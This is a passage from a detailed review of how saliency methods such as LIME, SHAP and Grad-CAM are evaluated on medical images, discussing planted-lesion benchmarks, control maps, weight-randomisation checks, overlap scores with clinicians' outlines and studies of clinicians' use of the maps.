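| Kernel SHAP | 0.442 | 0.031 | 0.310 | 0.017 | 0.281 | 0.041 |
| LIME | 0.460 | 0.025 | 0.387 | 0.010 | 0.394 | 0.015 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.068 | 0.019 | 0.245 |

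LIME came last of the three main methods on all three datasets. Grad-CAM clearly beat SHAP on the line pattern, but on the other backgrounds their distances differed by much less than the typical variation between images. The variants Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM had slightly worse distances than Grad-CAM on every dataset, and SHAP beat both on the wood and the varied textures.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the poor results of LIME and SHAP to hidden patches that make the image unfamiliar to the classifier. The results on varied textures offer some support for this. A network trained on thousands of backgrounds probably learns to ignore them, so a strange patch should affect its output less, and SHAP's distance was lowest on those textures. Comparing explanations with a known answer exposes this problem, which a deletion test with the same fill as LIME could miss.

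Even when the right answer is known, a method's rank can depend on how the maps are scored. On the line pattern, guided backpropagation ranked first of the 13 methods for distance but seventh for overlap, because the overlap score is more sensitive to faint noise across the background.

### Artificial lesions in brain scans

In *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) took MRI slices from about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five artificial lesions to each slice at random positions. The lesions resemble white matter hyperintensities, bright spots that are common in ageing brains. Each slice contained either round or irregular lesions, and the classifier had to tell which, so the lesions were the correct evidence. In the more natural task of separating healthy from diseased brains, it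 is hard to say which pixels are the correct evidence for "healthy".

If the lesions in a slice covered 500 pixels, the researchers took the 500 highest-scoring pixels of each map and calculated the share that fell inside a lesion. They tested seven methods, including Gradient SHAP but not LIME or Grad-CAM. Individual maps ranged from very good to very poor, even for accurate classifiers and correctly classified slices. Networks first trained on MRI scans produced better maps than similarly accurate networks first trained on photographs.

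Most maps missed some of the lesions. This isn't necessarily an error, because one round lesion is enough to show that a slice belongs to the round class, and the classifier may have ignored the rest. A score for planted evidence should therefore penalise highlights outside the lesions more than missed lesions. One such score is the share of a map's total importance that falls inside the lesions.

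*EXACT* (2024) includes these artificial-lesion scans in a platform for benchmarking explanation methods, so other researchers can run the same test.

### Control maps

A score means little without a baseline. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) tested 16 methods, including LIME and SHAP, on small images containing a T-shaped or L-shaped figure. They added four control maps: random noise, the image itself, and the Sobel and Laplace edge filters. When the figures could appear anywhere on a smoothly varying background, the Laplace filter beat nearly every method, although it uses no information about the classifier.

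The figures had sharp outlines, which made them easy for an edge filter to find. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, also found that edge filters did well on these figures. However, the filters failed on their MRI slices with artificial lesions because the lesions lacked clear edges. An edge filter's strength as a control therefore depends on the dataset.

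Each control map tests a different way of scoring well without describing the classifier. Random noise shows the score expected by chance. If a lesion covers 2% of the image, about 2% of the top pixels in a noise map will fall inside it. An edge filter shows how well a map can score from outlines alone. A blob in the centre of the image shows the effect of position. In da Silva's tissue patches, the label depends on whether there is a tumour in the central ninth of the patch, so a blob drawn there would score very well without using the classifier. It would not have this advantage on the brain scans with lesions at random positions.

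### Pixels that help the classifier but carry no sign of disease

Planted evidence shows where the information about the label is, which may differ from what the classifier relied on. Suppose a patch over a lesion has a brightness of 8, with 3 from the lesion and 5 from the film's exposure. A healthy patch beside it has a brightness of 5, all from the exposure. A good classifier can subtract the healthy patch's brightness from the first patch's to get the lesion's contribution of 3. Statisticians call the healthy patch a suppressor variable because it doesn't predict the disease by itself but helps the classifier remove unwanted variation.

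With a black fill, SHAP gives the lesion patch a score of 8 and the healthy patch −5, so 38% of the total absolute importance lies outside the lesion. This map describes the classifier correctly, because blacking out the healthy patch changes the output by 5. *XAI-TRIS* would count that 38% as a false positive, because it requires an important feature to have a statistical association with the label.

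Most of the methods in *XAI-TRIS* scored worse on smoothly varying backgrounds, where suppressors occur, than on uncorrelated noise. The paper argues that users expect maps to show features truly related to the diagnosis, and that fidelity measures are potentially circular. This is a reasonable case for measuring something besides fidelity. But because the paper's scores do that, a low score on a background with suppressors is weak evidence that a map misdescribes the classifier.

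Gjølbye and colleagues developed PatternLocal, a correction for LIME and similar methods. It uses the training images to check how each feature varies with the surrogate model's output. In the exposure example, the brightness of the healthy patch does not vary with the lesion's contribution, so the patch's score falls to zero. PatternLocal usually located the planted figures better than LIME, even after the researchers tuned every method's settings against the known answers. The correction helps someone looking for signs of disease, but it can hide a patch that the classifier uses.

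### Watermarks and the metal token

The pneumonia classifier relies on a hospital's metal token. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used watermarks on photographs of cats and dogs to test whether highlighting such a feature shows that a classifier depends on it. In one training set, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it appeared on half of each, and in the last on none.

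The network trained on unevenly distributed watermarks used them. Its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. A faithful method should therefore give the watermark more importance for this network than for the one trained on evenly distributed watermarks.

The five methods tested, which included Gradient SHAP but not LIME or Grad-CAM, barely distinguished the network trained with an informative watermark from the one trained with an uninformative watermark. For Gradient SHAP, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 68% of the variation in the importance of the watermark area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained 2%. The watermark's importance was even higher for a third network, which had been trained without watermarks.

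Some of this importance may be genuine. A network trained on evenly distributed watermarks may use the watermarked pixels to recover what lies beneath them, and a watermark can disturb a network that has never seen one. These explanations do not account as well for a further experiment, in which the researchers reversed the number coding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values, and retrained the networks. The networks performed about as well as before, but adding the watermark now lowered the importance Gradient SHAP gave that area instead of raising it. With an all-zero background, Gradient SHAP multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value, so pixels with high values tend to get high scores whatever they show.

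A Gradient SHAP map that highlights a token is therefore poor evidence that the classifier depends on the token. A hospital can test this more directly by adding the token to some X-rays, removing it from others and recording how the predictions change.

### Known signals in unaltered scans

The main objection to testing with artificial lesions is that they are simpler than real disease. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, add that inserting lesions turns the task into detecting artificial patterns. They instead used about 45,000 unaltered brain scans and chose prediction targets that depend on a single known structure.

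One target was the volume of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. A network could estimate this volume indirectly from the size of the whole brain or from signs of ageing elsewhere. The researchers therefore used measurements of other structures to remove the variation that the caudate shares with them, and trained the network to predict what was left. As a check, they trained networks on scans with the target structure and the surrounding 2 cm blanked out. These networks could predict almost nothing, so a network that succeeds on complete scans must be using that area.

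The table shows how often the correct structure was among the map's three highest-scoring brain regions. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several noisy copies of the scan.

| Target | Grad-CAM, last layer | Grad-CAM, earlier layer | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 71% | 90% | 99% |
| Putamen, brightness | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Caudate, volume | 84% | 8% | 100% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 65% | 99% |
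| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 0% | 100% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 68% | 4% | 99% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61% | 18% | 99% |

Grad-CAM's coarse grid may not fully explain its poor results, because the earlier layer, which has a finer grid, did better on only two of the eight targets and worse on four. The type of prediction may also have contributed, since these networks estimated a quantity and Grad-CAM's ReLU step discards evidence that the quantity is low. The results are a serious reason for caution when using Grad-CAM on 3D brain scans, but they may not apply to a classifier that detects large areas of pneumonia. The study did not test LIME or SHAP.

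When Siegel and colleagues ran the same methods on ordinary photographs, the ranking reversed, with Grad-CAM doing well and SmoothGrad doing worse. SmoothGrad also did poorly in Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' study, with distances of 0.25 to 0.32.

A method's failure to find an obvious planted shape can be a reason to doubt it on diffuse disease, but whether it will also fail on real scans depends on the cause. SmoothGrad failed on textured shapes but found the right structure in almost every brain scan. If LIME fails because the fill is unfamiliar, it may also fail on X-rays with that fill. Success on an easy case is even weaker evidence, as the edge filters show.

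### Randomising the classifier's weights

Another test needs no planted evidence. A network's weights contain everything it learned in training, so replacing them with random numbers should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrated this with the formula

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

whose gradient is (w₁, w₂). Changing the weights changes the gradient, and a map that stayed the same could not be describing the formula. For real networks, they randomised all the weights at once, one layer after another so that the changes accumulated, or a single layer at a time. In a related test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

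Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests, but guided backpropagation failed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes how its map looked similar even after every layer had changed. Methods that multiply the gradient by the image also kept the outline of the object, because the outline comes from the image. Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP include a similar multiplication, so their maps could still show the ribs after an X-ray classifier is randomised.

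It is difficult to judge how much a map has changed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists the three scores used in the original tests: rank correlation of the pixels, structural similarity, and a correlation based on the directions of edges. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that some of these scores distinguished between maps that looked very similar.

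The choice of images also affects the result. If an image contains one object on a plain background, the maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight that object because there is nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. With these images, the trained network's maps highlighted the relevant object and differed from the random network's maps, and guided backpropagation passed the test.

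This may help explain why guided backpropagation did so well on the planted shapes. The shapes' clear edges may also have helped. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did not include an edge filter as a control, so their results cannot rule this out.

Passing the randomisation test is a minimum requirement. An edge filter fails the test because its map never changes, but a method that draws new random noise for every map passes.

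### Reliability and agreement of the measures

All these tests judge explanation methods. Judging a fidelity measure also requires scoring the same maps with that measure and checking whether it ranks them in the known order. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues and Oliveira and colleagues compared maps with the planted evidence, but neither group reported whether a deletion or insertion test would have ranked the maps the same way.

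Zheng and colleagues came closer when they added noise to Grad-CAM maps, because they knew the correct order of the maps. Simple removal passed this test on one set of photographs but failed on the other, so a measure needs checking on each new dataset. The test also covers only one method at a time. A measure could rank noisy Grad-CAM maps correctly and still score Grad-CAM above SHAP because Grad-CAM's maps are smoother.

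A measure must also be reliable. If it ranks LIME above SHAP on some X-rays and below it on others, with no pattern, the average may depend mostly on which X-rays the study included. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite work by Tomsett and colleagues that found removal-based measures unreliable, and attribute this to the unfamiliar images that removal creates. A reliable measure can still be wrong if it puts the maps in the same wrong order every time.

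The measures rarely agree, and agreement would not be reassuring anyway because they share the same weaknesses. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues scored 11 methods, including Grad-CAM but not LIME or SHAP, on photographs and ten medical datasets. They used six measures covering faithfulness, stability and what they call localisation, which they assessed by restoring the highest-ranked regions of a blurred image and recording the classifier's response.

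These groups of measures ranked the methods differently, and the rankings also changed with the network and the type of image. On a ResNet-50 network, Grad-CAM had an average rank of 2.67 for photographs but 7.78 for CT images, where 1 is best. On a vision transformer, it ranked first for CT. Each average combines all six measures, which can hide large differences. For photographs on the transformer, Grad-CAM tied with a smoothed version of integrated gradients at 3.33, although Grad-CAM's maps changed almost three times as much when the image changed slightly (0.40 against 0.15). Since nobody knows the correct maps for these images, the study cannot show whether Grad-CAM became less faithful on CT or the measures became less accurate.

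## Comparing maps with clinicians' markings and decisions

Real scans don't come with a correct map, but a radiologist can usually show where the disease is. Many studies therefore use a radiologist's outline instead, or ask clinicians what they think of the maps. These studies measure plausibility or usefulness, although some papers present the results as evidence of fidelity.

### Overlap scores

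Let H be the set of pixels that a map marks as important and L the set of pixels inside the radiologist's outline. The two most common scores are

IoU = |H ∩ L| / |H ∪ L|

Dice = 2 × |H ∩ L| / ( |H| + |L| )

where H ∩ L contains the pixels in both sets, H ∪ L contains the pixels in either, and the bars count them. If a map marks 600 pixels, the lesion covers 400 and they share 200, IoU is 200/800 = 0.25 and Dice is 400/1,000 = 0.40. Dice always equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores rank the maps of a single image identically. A paper that reports a Dice of 0.40 has not found better maps than one that reports an IoU of 0.25.

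A pointing test uses only the map's highest-scoring pixel. *MedicalPatchNet*, which describes a chest X-ray classifier, defines the hit rate as the proportion of cases in which this pixel falls inside the expert's outline. Another measure is the share of the map's total score that lies inside the outline. It doesn't require deciding which pixels count as marked.

None of these formulas uses the classifier's output, so a low score may mean either that the map misdescribes a classifier that used the lesion or that it correctly describes one that relied on something else, such as a hospital's metal token. A high score is ambiguous too, because even a control map with a blob in the centre will usually hit an enlarged heart. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, rule out human annotations as a measure of fidelity because the people who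 draw them do not know how the model reached its decision.

### Choices that move the score

IoU and Dice require a threshold that separates marked pixels from unmarked ones. Suppose a Grad-CAM grid of 7 × 7 cells has a single non-zero cell, centred on a square lesion of 20 × 20 pixels in an image of 224 × 224. Bilinear enlargement turns this cell into a smooth peak over the lesion. Marking every pixel above 20% of the maximum selects about 1,960 pixels and gives an IoU of 0.20. A threshold of 50% gives 0.63, and one of 80% gives 0.22 because it selects only 88 pixels. The same map counts as a hit in the pointing test whatever the threshold.

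A single threshold can also favour some methods because of how many pixels their maps mark. If a SHAP map marks 100 pixels, all inside a lesion of 400 pixels, its IoU is 0.25. A Grad-CAM map that marks 1,000 pixels and covers the whole lesion scores 0.40, although most of the marked pixels are healthy tissue. Taking the same number of pixels from each map removes this effect. If that number equals the size of the lesion and a share s of the marked pixels falls inside the lesion, IoU is s / (2 − s), so a map with half its marked pixels in the lesion scores 0.33.

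The treatment of negative scores affects LIME and SHAP but not Grad-CAM, which has none. If the scores in a SHAP map add up to 6 in the lesion, 2 in other tissue and −4 along a clear lung border, the lesion contains 75% of the total when only positive scores are counted, but 50% when absolute values are used. Jin and colleagues set negative values to zero, capped the highest 1% of values, rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and smoothed it. Each of these steps can change how much of a map falls inside an outline.

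Large lesions are easier to hit by chance. For a random map that marks as many pixels as the lesion contains, the expected IoU is about 0.11 if the lesion covers 20% of the image and 0.005 if it covers 1%. Studies with different mixes of disease are therefore hard to compare. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports a hit rate of 96% for enlarged hearts at one site and 5% for thickening of the lung lining at another, with the same network and method.

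Clinicians' markings may be boxes or outlines. A circle fills 79% of the square drawn around it, so a map that matches a round lesion perfectly has an IoU of 0.79 with the box.

Results also depend on which cases researchers include. Chapagai and colleagues compared a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, with a vision transformer on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. For all the findings that radiologists had marked, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 54% for the DenseNet and 37% for the transformer. For only the findings that each network had detected, the rates were 69% and 15%, so leaving out missed findings roughly tripled the gap.

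The way a researcher scores empty maps can reverse the ranking of two methods. If one method averages 0.40 on 80 images and returns empty maps for another 20, its overall average is 0.40 when the researcher drops the empty maps and 0.32 when the researcher counts them as zero. A second method that averages 0.35 on all 100 images therefore ranks higher only if empty maps count as zero. This matters in practice for SHAP with a blurred fill, which produced some empty maps in the brain scan study by Blake and colleagues.

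### Fidelity and plausibility on the same brain scans

Jin and colleagues measured both properties for 16 methods, so their study is one of the best sources on how far the two properties diverge. Their main classifier labelled gliomas, a type of brain tumour, as lower-grade or high-grade. It used four kinds of MRI image, called sequences, from each patient and classified 88% of test cases correctly on average.

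The researchers measured fidelity with a deletion test that tracked the classifier's accuracy. The score is the difference between the resulting curve and the curve for random removal, so higher is better. To assess plausibility, they calculated the maps' overlap with tumour outlines and asked six neurosurgeons how well the maps matched their clinical judgement.

The neurosurgeons' comments led to a further measure. They cared about which sequence a map highlighted as well as where, and one reported spending 90% of the reading time on T1C, a sequence taken after an injection of contrast agent. The researchers therefore weighted the sequences:

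score = Σ φₘ × (share of the map for sequence m inside the tumour) / Σ φₘ

Here φₘ is the importance of sequence m to the classifier. On real scans, the researchers estimated it with Shapley values, treating the tumour region in each sequence as a player. The result still measures plausibility, because the outlines come from people.

The same formula measures fidelity when an experiment has established what the classifier uses. Jin and colleagues generated artificial tumours whose shape on T1C always matched the label, while the shape on another sequence, FLAIR, matched it 70% of the time. They trained a second classifier on these images and tested it on tumours whose shape matched the label on only one of the two sequences. The classifier was right 99% of the time when that sequence was T1C and never when it was FLAIR, so it relied on T1C alone. The table gives the average scores for eight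 of the 16 methods. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Deletion test | Artificial tumours | Share inside real tumours | IoU | Neurosurgeons' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
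| DeepLIFT | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.6 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0 |

Of the 16 methods, LIME came first on the deletion test but third from last for the share of its scores that fell inside the real tumours. The rank correlation between the two measures across all the methods was only about 0.16. DeepLIFT did best on overlap with the tumours, while the neurosurgeons preferred SmoothGrad.

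LIME's first place on the deletion test is not reliable evidence of fidelity either. It ranked 13th on the artificial tumours, where the researchers knew what the classifier used. The top three methods on the deletion test (LIME, Shapley value sampling and a method that removes one superpixel at a time) all compute their maps by replacing parts of the image. This gives them an advantage because the test also replaces parts of the image.

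Grad-CAM did badly in almost every column. It produces a single map, which the researchers copied to all four sequences. The copying does not explain its score of 0.02 on the artificial tumours, because only the T1C map counted towards that score.

The ratings are the weakest part of the study. The neurosurgeons, five of whom were still in training, saw maps for only two scans, one graded correctly and one incorrectly. They agreed little more than they would have by chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.26 with IoU, so overlap with an outline is a poor substitute even for clinicians' judgement of plausibility.

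### Chest X-rays marked by radiologists

An early study of chest X-rays, *Assessing the (un)trustworthiness of saliency maps for localizing abnormalities in medical imaging* (2020), by Arun and colleagues, is one source for the warning that maps for different diagnoses of the same image can be nearly identical.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022), the best-known localisation study, tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, on ten common findings. A separate group of radiologists marked the same findings to provide a human benchmark. This benchmark matters because radiologists do not agree perfectly about where a finding begins and ends, so even an expert would not score 100%. The maps located the findings less accurately than the radiologists did. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were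 small or had complex shapes, and it was smaller when the classifier was more confident.

Chapagai and colleagues repeated the comparison with newly trained networks on 520 findings from this benchmark. The radiologists' chosen points fell inside the reference outline 89% of the time, compared with 58% for Grad-CAM's highest point on the DenseNet and 38% on the transformer. Grad-CAM's shortfall against radiologists has therefore persisted for four years and appears in two very different kinds of network.

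A further check suggests different causes for the two low hit rates. The DenseNet averages each feature map before a single final layer, so the cells of the Grad-CAM map, before the ReLU step, add up to the diagnosis score apart from a constant. Errors in the map's weighting therefore cannot explain its misses. More likely causes are that the classifier used other parts of the image, that the 10 × 10 grid is too coarse, or that cells respond to tissue outside their own square.

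The transformer has no such guarantee. Its Grad-CAM maps were spread almost evenly over the image, and the proportion of the map inside the chest correlated only weakly with the same proportion for LIME and SHAP (0.08 to 0.22). The LIME and SHAP proportions correlated much more strongly with each other (0.51 to 0.62). The Grad-CAM map is a more likely source of the problem here, and Chapagai and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as a weak explainer for this network.

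### Whether a plausible map means a correct prediction

Hospitals might still find plausibility useful if implausible maps exposed wrong predictions. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training images (NIH, near Washington), from Stanford, and from two hospitals in Hanoi. The test covered 303,768 decisions for each network. For every map, they calculated

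enrichment = (share of the map's total inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

An evenly spread map scores 1. Between 47% and 66% of a network's positive findings were false alarms, so a working warning signal would have been valuable.

The DenseNet's correct and false alarms had similarly plausible Grad-CAM maps, with median enrichments between 1.55 and 1.67. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen correct alarm had a higher enrichment than a false one, where 50% is chance. For Grad-CAM, the result was 48% at NIH, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi. LIME gave 50%, 41% and 60%, and SHAP gave 45% at NIH and 56% in Hanoi. The classifier's confidence distinguished correct from false alarms better than the maps did at every site, with 61% to 69%.

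Combining enrichment with confidence did not improve error detection. The researchers fitted the combination on NIH data, as a hospital would have to do before installing the software elsewhere, and the largest gain consistent with their results was about one percentage point. In Hanoi, the combination made the DenseNet's error detection worse. More plausible maps were slightly more likely to accompany errors at NIH, but more likely to accompany correct results in Hanoi. The different mix of findings at the two sites probably explains much of this reversal.

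Enrichment is a crude measure of plausibility because a map scores equally well whether it highlights the correct lung or the wrong one, a difference a radiologist would notice. Jin and colleagues used a stricter standard, tumour outlines. For 12 of their 16 methods, the average score differed significantly between correct and incorrect predictions, but the scores overlapped so much that a doctor could not have told from one map whether the prediction was correct.

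### What clinicians prefer

Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE, which also uses random masks but scores single pixels. They asked two radiologists to score maps of ten mammograms for agreement with the regions that the radiologists themselves considered important, from 0 (completely different) to 3 (complete agreement). No map received a 3. Averaging the published scores gives the following results:

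| | LIME | RISE | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Second radiologist | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Rafferty and colleagues conclude that RISE performed best, but only the first radiologist's scores support this. The second preferred SHAP and scored RISE no higher than LIME. The study supports the conclusion that all three methods produced implausible maps, but ten images and two radiologists who disagree are not enough to rank the methods.

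A poor match with clinicians' markings doesn't show that a map is unfaithful, because even an accurate classifier can rely on irrelevant features. Rafferty and colleagues assume that the explanation methods were to blame for the poor maps, since the classifier was right for 96% of 56 test images. All three methods in their study tended to highlight the black background on the same mammograms, usually those with an irregular breast shape. The classifier may have responded to the background there, or hiding parts of an image, which all three methods do, may have caused the same error in each of them.

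A larger group of clinicians had a clearer preference. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues (2024) showed 26 clinicians, eight of them radiologists, Grad-CAM and LIME maps for pneumonia on X-rays and COVID-19 on CT scans. Nineteen preferred Grad-CAM and six preferred LIME. If clinicians had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.5% of the time.

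The preference was partly about the display. The Grad-CAM maps were coloured overlays, whereas the LIME pictures covered less important areas in grey, and some participants worried that the grey would hide essential details. However, 13 participants thought the colours made the scans harder to read. The gap might have been smaller if the researchers had drawn both methods' scores in the same way.

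Ihongbe and colleagues left SHAP out of the survey because, in initial experiments, they judged Grad-CAM and LIME to be more stable and more accurate at locating the relevant areas. The survey therefore shows which of those two methods clinicians preferred, but not how they would have judged SHAP.

In the same survey, 11 clinicians reported more trust in AI systems after seeing the maps, 12 were unsure and three reported no change. Only four had known about such explanation tools beforehand. These answers don't show whether the added trust was deserved, because the participants did not diagnose cases with and without the maps.

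### Whether the maps improve decisions

Measuring how useful maps are requires people to make decisions with them. Knapič, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain*, asked 60 laypeople to judge whether images of the digestive tract showed bleeding. Each person judged 16 images without help and then the same images with maps from LIME, SHAP or CIU, a method that does not use a surrogate model. Twenty people used each method.

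| | LIME | SHAP | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without maps, out of 16 | 13.95 | 14.05 | 14.30 |
| Correct with maps, out of 16 | 14.15 | 13.40 | 14.90 |
| Satisfaction, from 0 to 5 | 2.00 | 3.20 | 3.75 |

No method significantly changed the number of correct decisions. SHAP users were significantly more satisfied than LIME users, but they made slightly fewer correct decisions with the maps than without, and took about 50% longer than LIME users to finish the study. Satisfaction was therefore a poor guide to performance. People already got about 14 of the 16 images right without maps, so the experiment had little chance of finding a benefit. Its results also may not apply to doctors.

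The evidence from clinicians is mixed. Ihongbe and colleagues cite a study of tuberculosis diagnosis on chest X-rays, in which 77% of 13 physicians were more accurate with visual explanations than without them. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which explanations did not offset the harm that a systematically biased model did to clinicians' decisions. These results are compatible, because a map can help a physician find a lesion when the classifier is right but fail to reveal when the classifier is wrong.

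Weak reporting makes the wider literature harder to use. *Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts*, a survey of studies in which medical practitioners judged explanations, found that few of the studies tested their results for statistical significance. Many also left out basic details such as what participants saw on the screen, and the display alone could explain a preference like the one for Grad-CAM over LIME.

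### The case for approximate explanations

Critics object that LIME, SHAP and similar methods approximate a classifier's reasoning instead of reproducing it. Defenders agree but argue that an approximation can still be useful in a hospital. They expect it to improve users' functional understanding (how well they understand the system's behavior), make clinicians and AI more accurate as a team, and help clinicians justify decisions that draw on the system's output. They do not claim that it fully solves the problem of opaque AI.

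Functional understanding needs some fidelity, but not perfect fidelity. If hiding a lung opacity usually lowers the predicted probability of pneumonia, a map that highlights the opacity helps a clinician anticipate the classifier's behaviour, even if the map's scores are inexact. A deletion test can check how well the map predicts the effect of hiding a region. Users also need to know that the map is approximate, but Jin and colleagues found that doctors tended to treat maps as completely faithful and to accept or reject the classifier's suggestion based on whether the map looked plausible.

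Experiments are needed to determine whether maps make clinicians and classifiers more accurate together, and the results may be unrelated to fidelity. A map that marks the inflamed lung could help a tired radiologist find the infection even if the classifier relied on the metal token, and a reader study would correctly record a benefit.

The claim that maps can justify a prediction is the hardest part of their defence to reconcile with the evidence. A clinician who trusts a classifier's prediction because the map highlights the lung is assuming that plausible maps are linked to correct predictions. In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, that link was weak at best and changed direction between hospitals. The clinician has a better justification if the map draws attention to an abnormality visible on the scan itself, because the abnormality is then the reason for the diagnosis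 and the map only helped the clinician find it.

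## What head-to-head studies on medical images found

Da Silva's lymph node study is the most detailed recent comparison of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on medical images. It measured how well the maps overlapped with pathologists' outlines and how much the prediction fell when the highest-scoring pixels were removed. Different methods scored best on the two measures. Most other comparisons are smaller or less well described, and one relies entirely on the researchers' visual judgement.

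### Overlap and deletion on lymph node tissue

Da Silva used PatchCamelyon, a public collection of 220,026 small images of stained lymph node tissue from two Dutch hospitals. Three convolutional networks detected breast cancer metastases in these images, with AUCs of 0.968 (VGG19), 0.974 (ResNet50) and 0.987 (EfficientNetB3).

The study included Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which takes a weighted average of the gradients rather than a simple one so that it can pick out several separate objects. It also included two versions of LIME, one averaged over three segmentation algorithms and one using square grids. For SHAP, it used Deep SHAP.

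The overlap scores come from 2,847 tumour patches outlined by pathologists. Da Silva replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the image mean in the deletion test and revealed them on a blurred copy in the insertion test. The table gives overlap for each network and averages the other scores over the three networks. Lower is better for deletion and time, and higher is better for the rest.

| Method | IoU, VGG19 | IoU, ResNet50 | IoU, EfficientNetB3 | AOPC | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per image |
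|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| LIME, three segmentations | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 31.7 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 8.3 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 14.2 |

Grad-CAM++ had the best overlap on every network, and plain Grad-CAM had the worst. On EfficientNetB3, the five methods ranked in the same order at three thresholds for marking pixels, so the choice of threshold does not explain the ranking.

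The difference in how Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ weight gradients explains the gap between their overlap scores better than grid size does. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.11 to 0.14 higher than plain Grad-CAM on the same grid. Da Silva partly attributes plain Grad-CAM's poor overlap to its coarse grid, which would have only about 3 × 3 cells on ResNet50 and EfficientNetB3. But plain Grad-CAM's overlap was lowest on VGG19, whose last convolutional layer has a finer grid of about 6 × 6 cells.

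Plain Grad-CAM's low overlap with the pathologists' outlines is also weak evidence that it misrepresented the classifiers. On ResNet50, it weights the feature maps in the same proportions as the network's final layer does. Grad-CAM++ changes those weights, so its maps describe the final layer less exactly, even though they matched the outlines better on this network.

Deep SHAP led on AOPC, insertion and deletion, and all three measures ranked the five methods in the same order. Da Silva attributes its lead to the mathematical guarantees of Shapley values and to Deep SHAP's use of the network's own computations. Another possible explanation is that the test removed individual pixels, which favours Deep SHAP's speckled maps over the smoother maps of Grad-CAM and LIME. LIME also hid superpixels behind black while the deletion test used the image mean, so it lost the advantage of being tested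 with its own fill. A speckled control map would have shown how much of Deep SHAP's lead came from the texture of its maps.

The agreement between AOPC and deletion adds little evidence, because the two scores should add up to the same total for every method. But the totals range from 0.76 for Grad-CAM to 0.82 for Deep SHAP. Rounding cannot explain a difference that large, so the two calculations must have differed in a way the paper does not describe.

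### Doubts about the lymph node statistics

The published significance tests do not fit the averages. For EfficientNetB3, da Silva reports that Grad-CAM++ had significantly better overlap than plain Grad-CAM and square-grid LIME, but not than Deep SHAP (p = 0.12) or averaged LIME (p = 0.09). The average scores for Grad-CAM++ and Deep SHAP differ by 0.06. Given the reported standard deviations and 2,847 patches, that is at least about ten times the standard error of the difference, whatever the correlation between the two scores. The test compares ranks rather than averages, but a non-significant result would still be surprising with such a large difference.

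The number of patches is also unclear. Da Silva excluded misclassified patches and maps that marked less than 5% of the pixels, which should leave a different number for each network and method, yet used 2,847 for every confidence interval. Even if that number is correct, the intervals are probably too narrow, because patches from the same slide resemble one another and are not fully independent.

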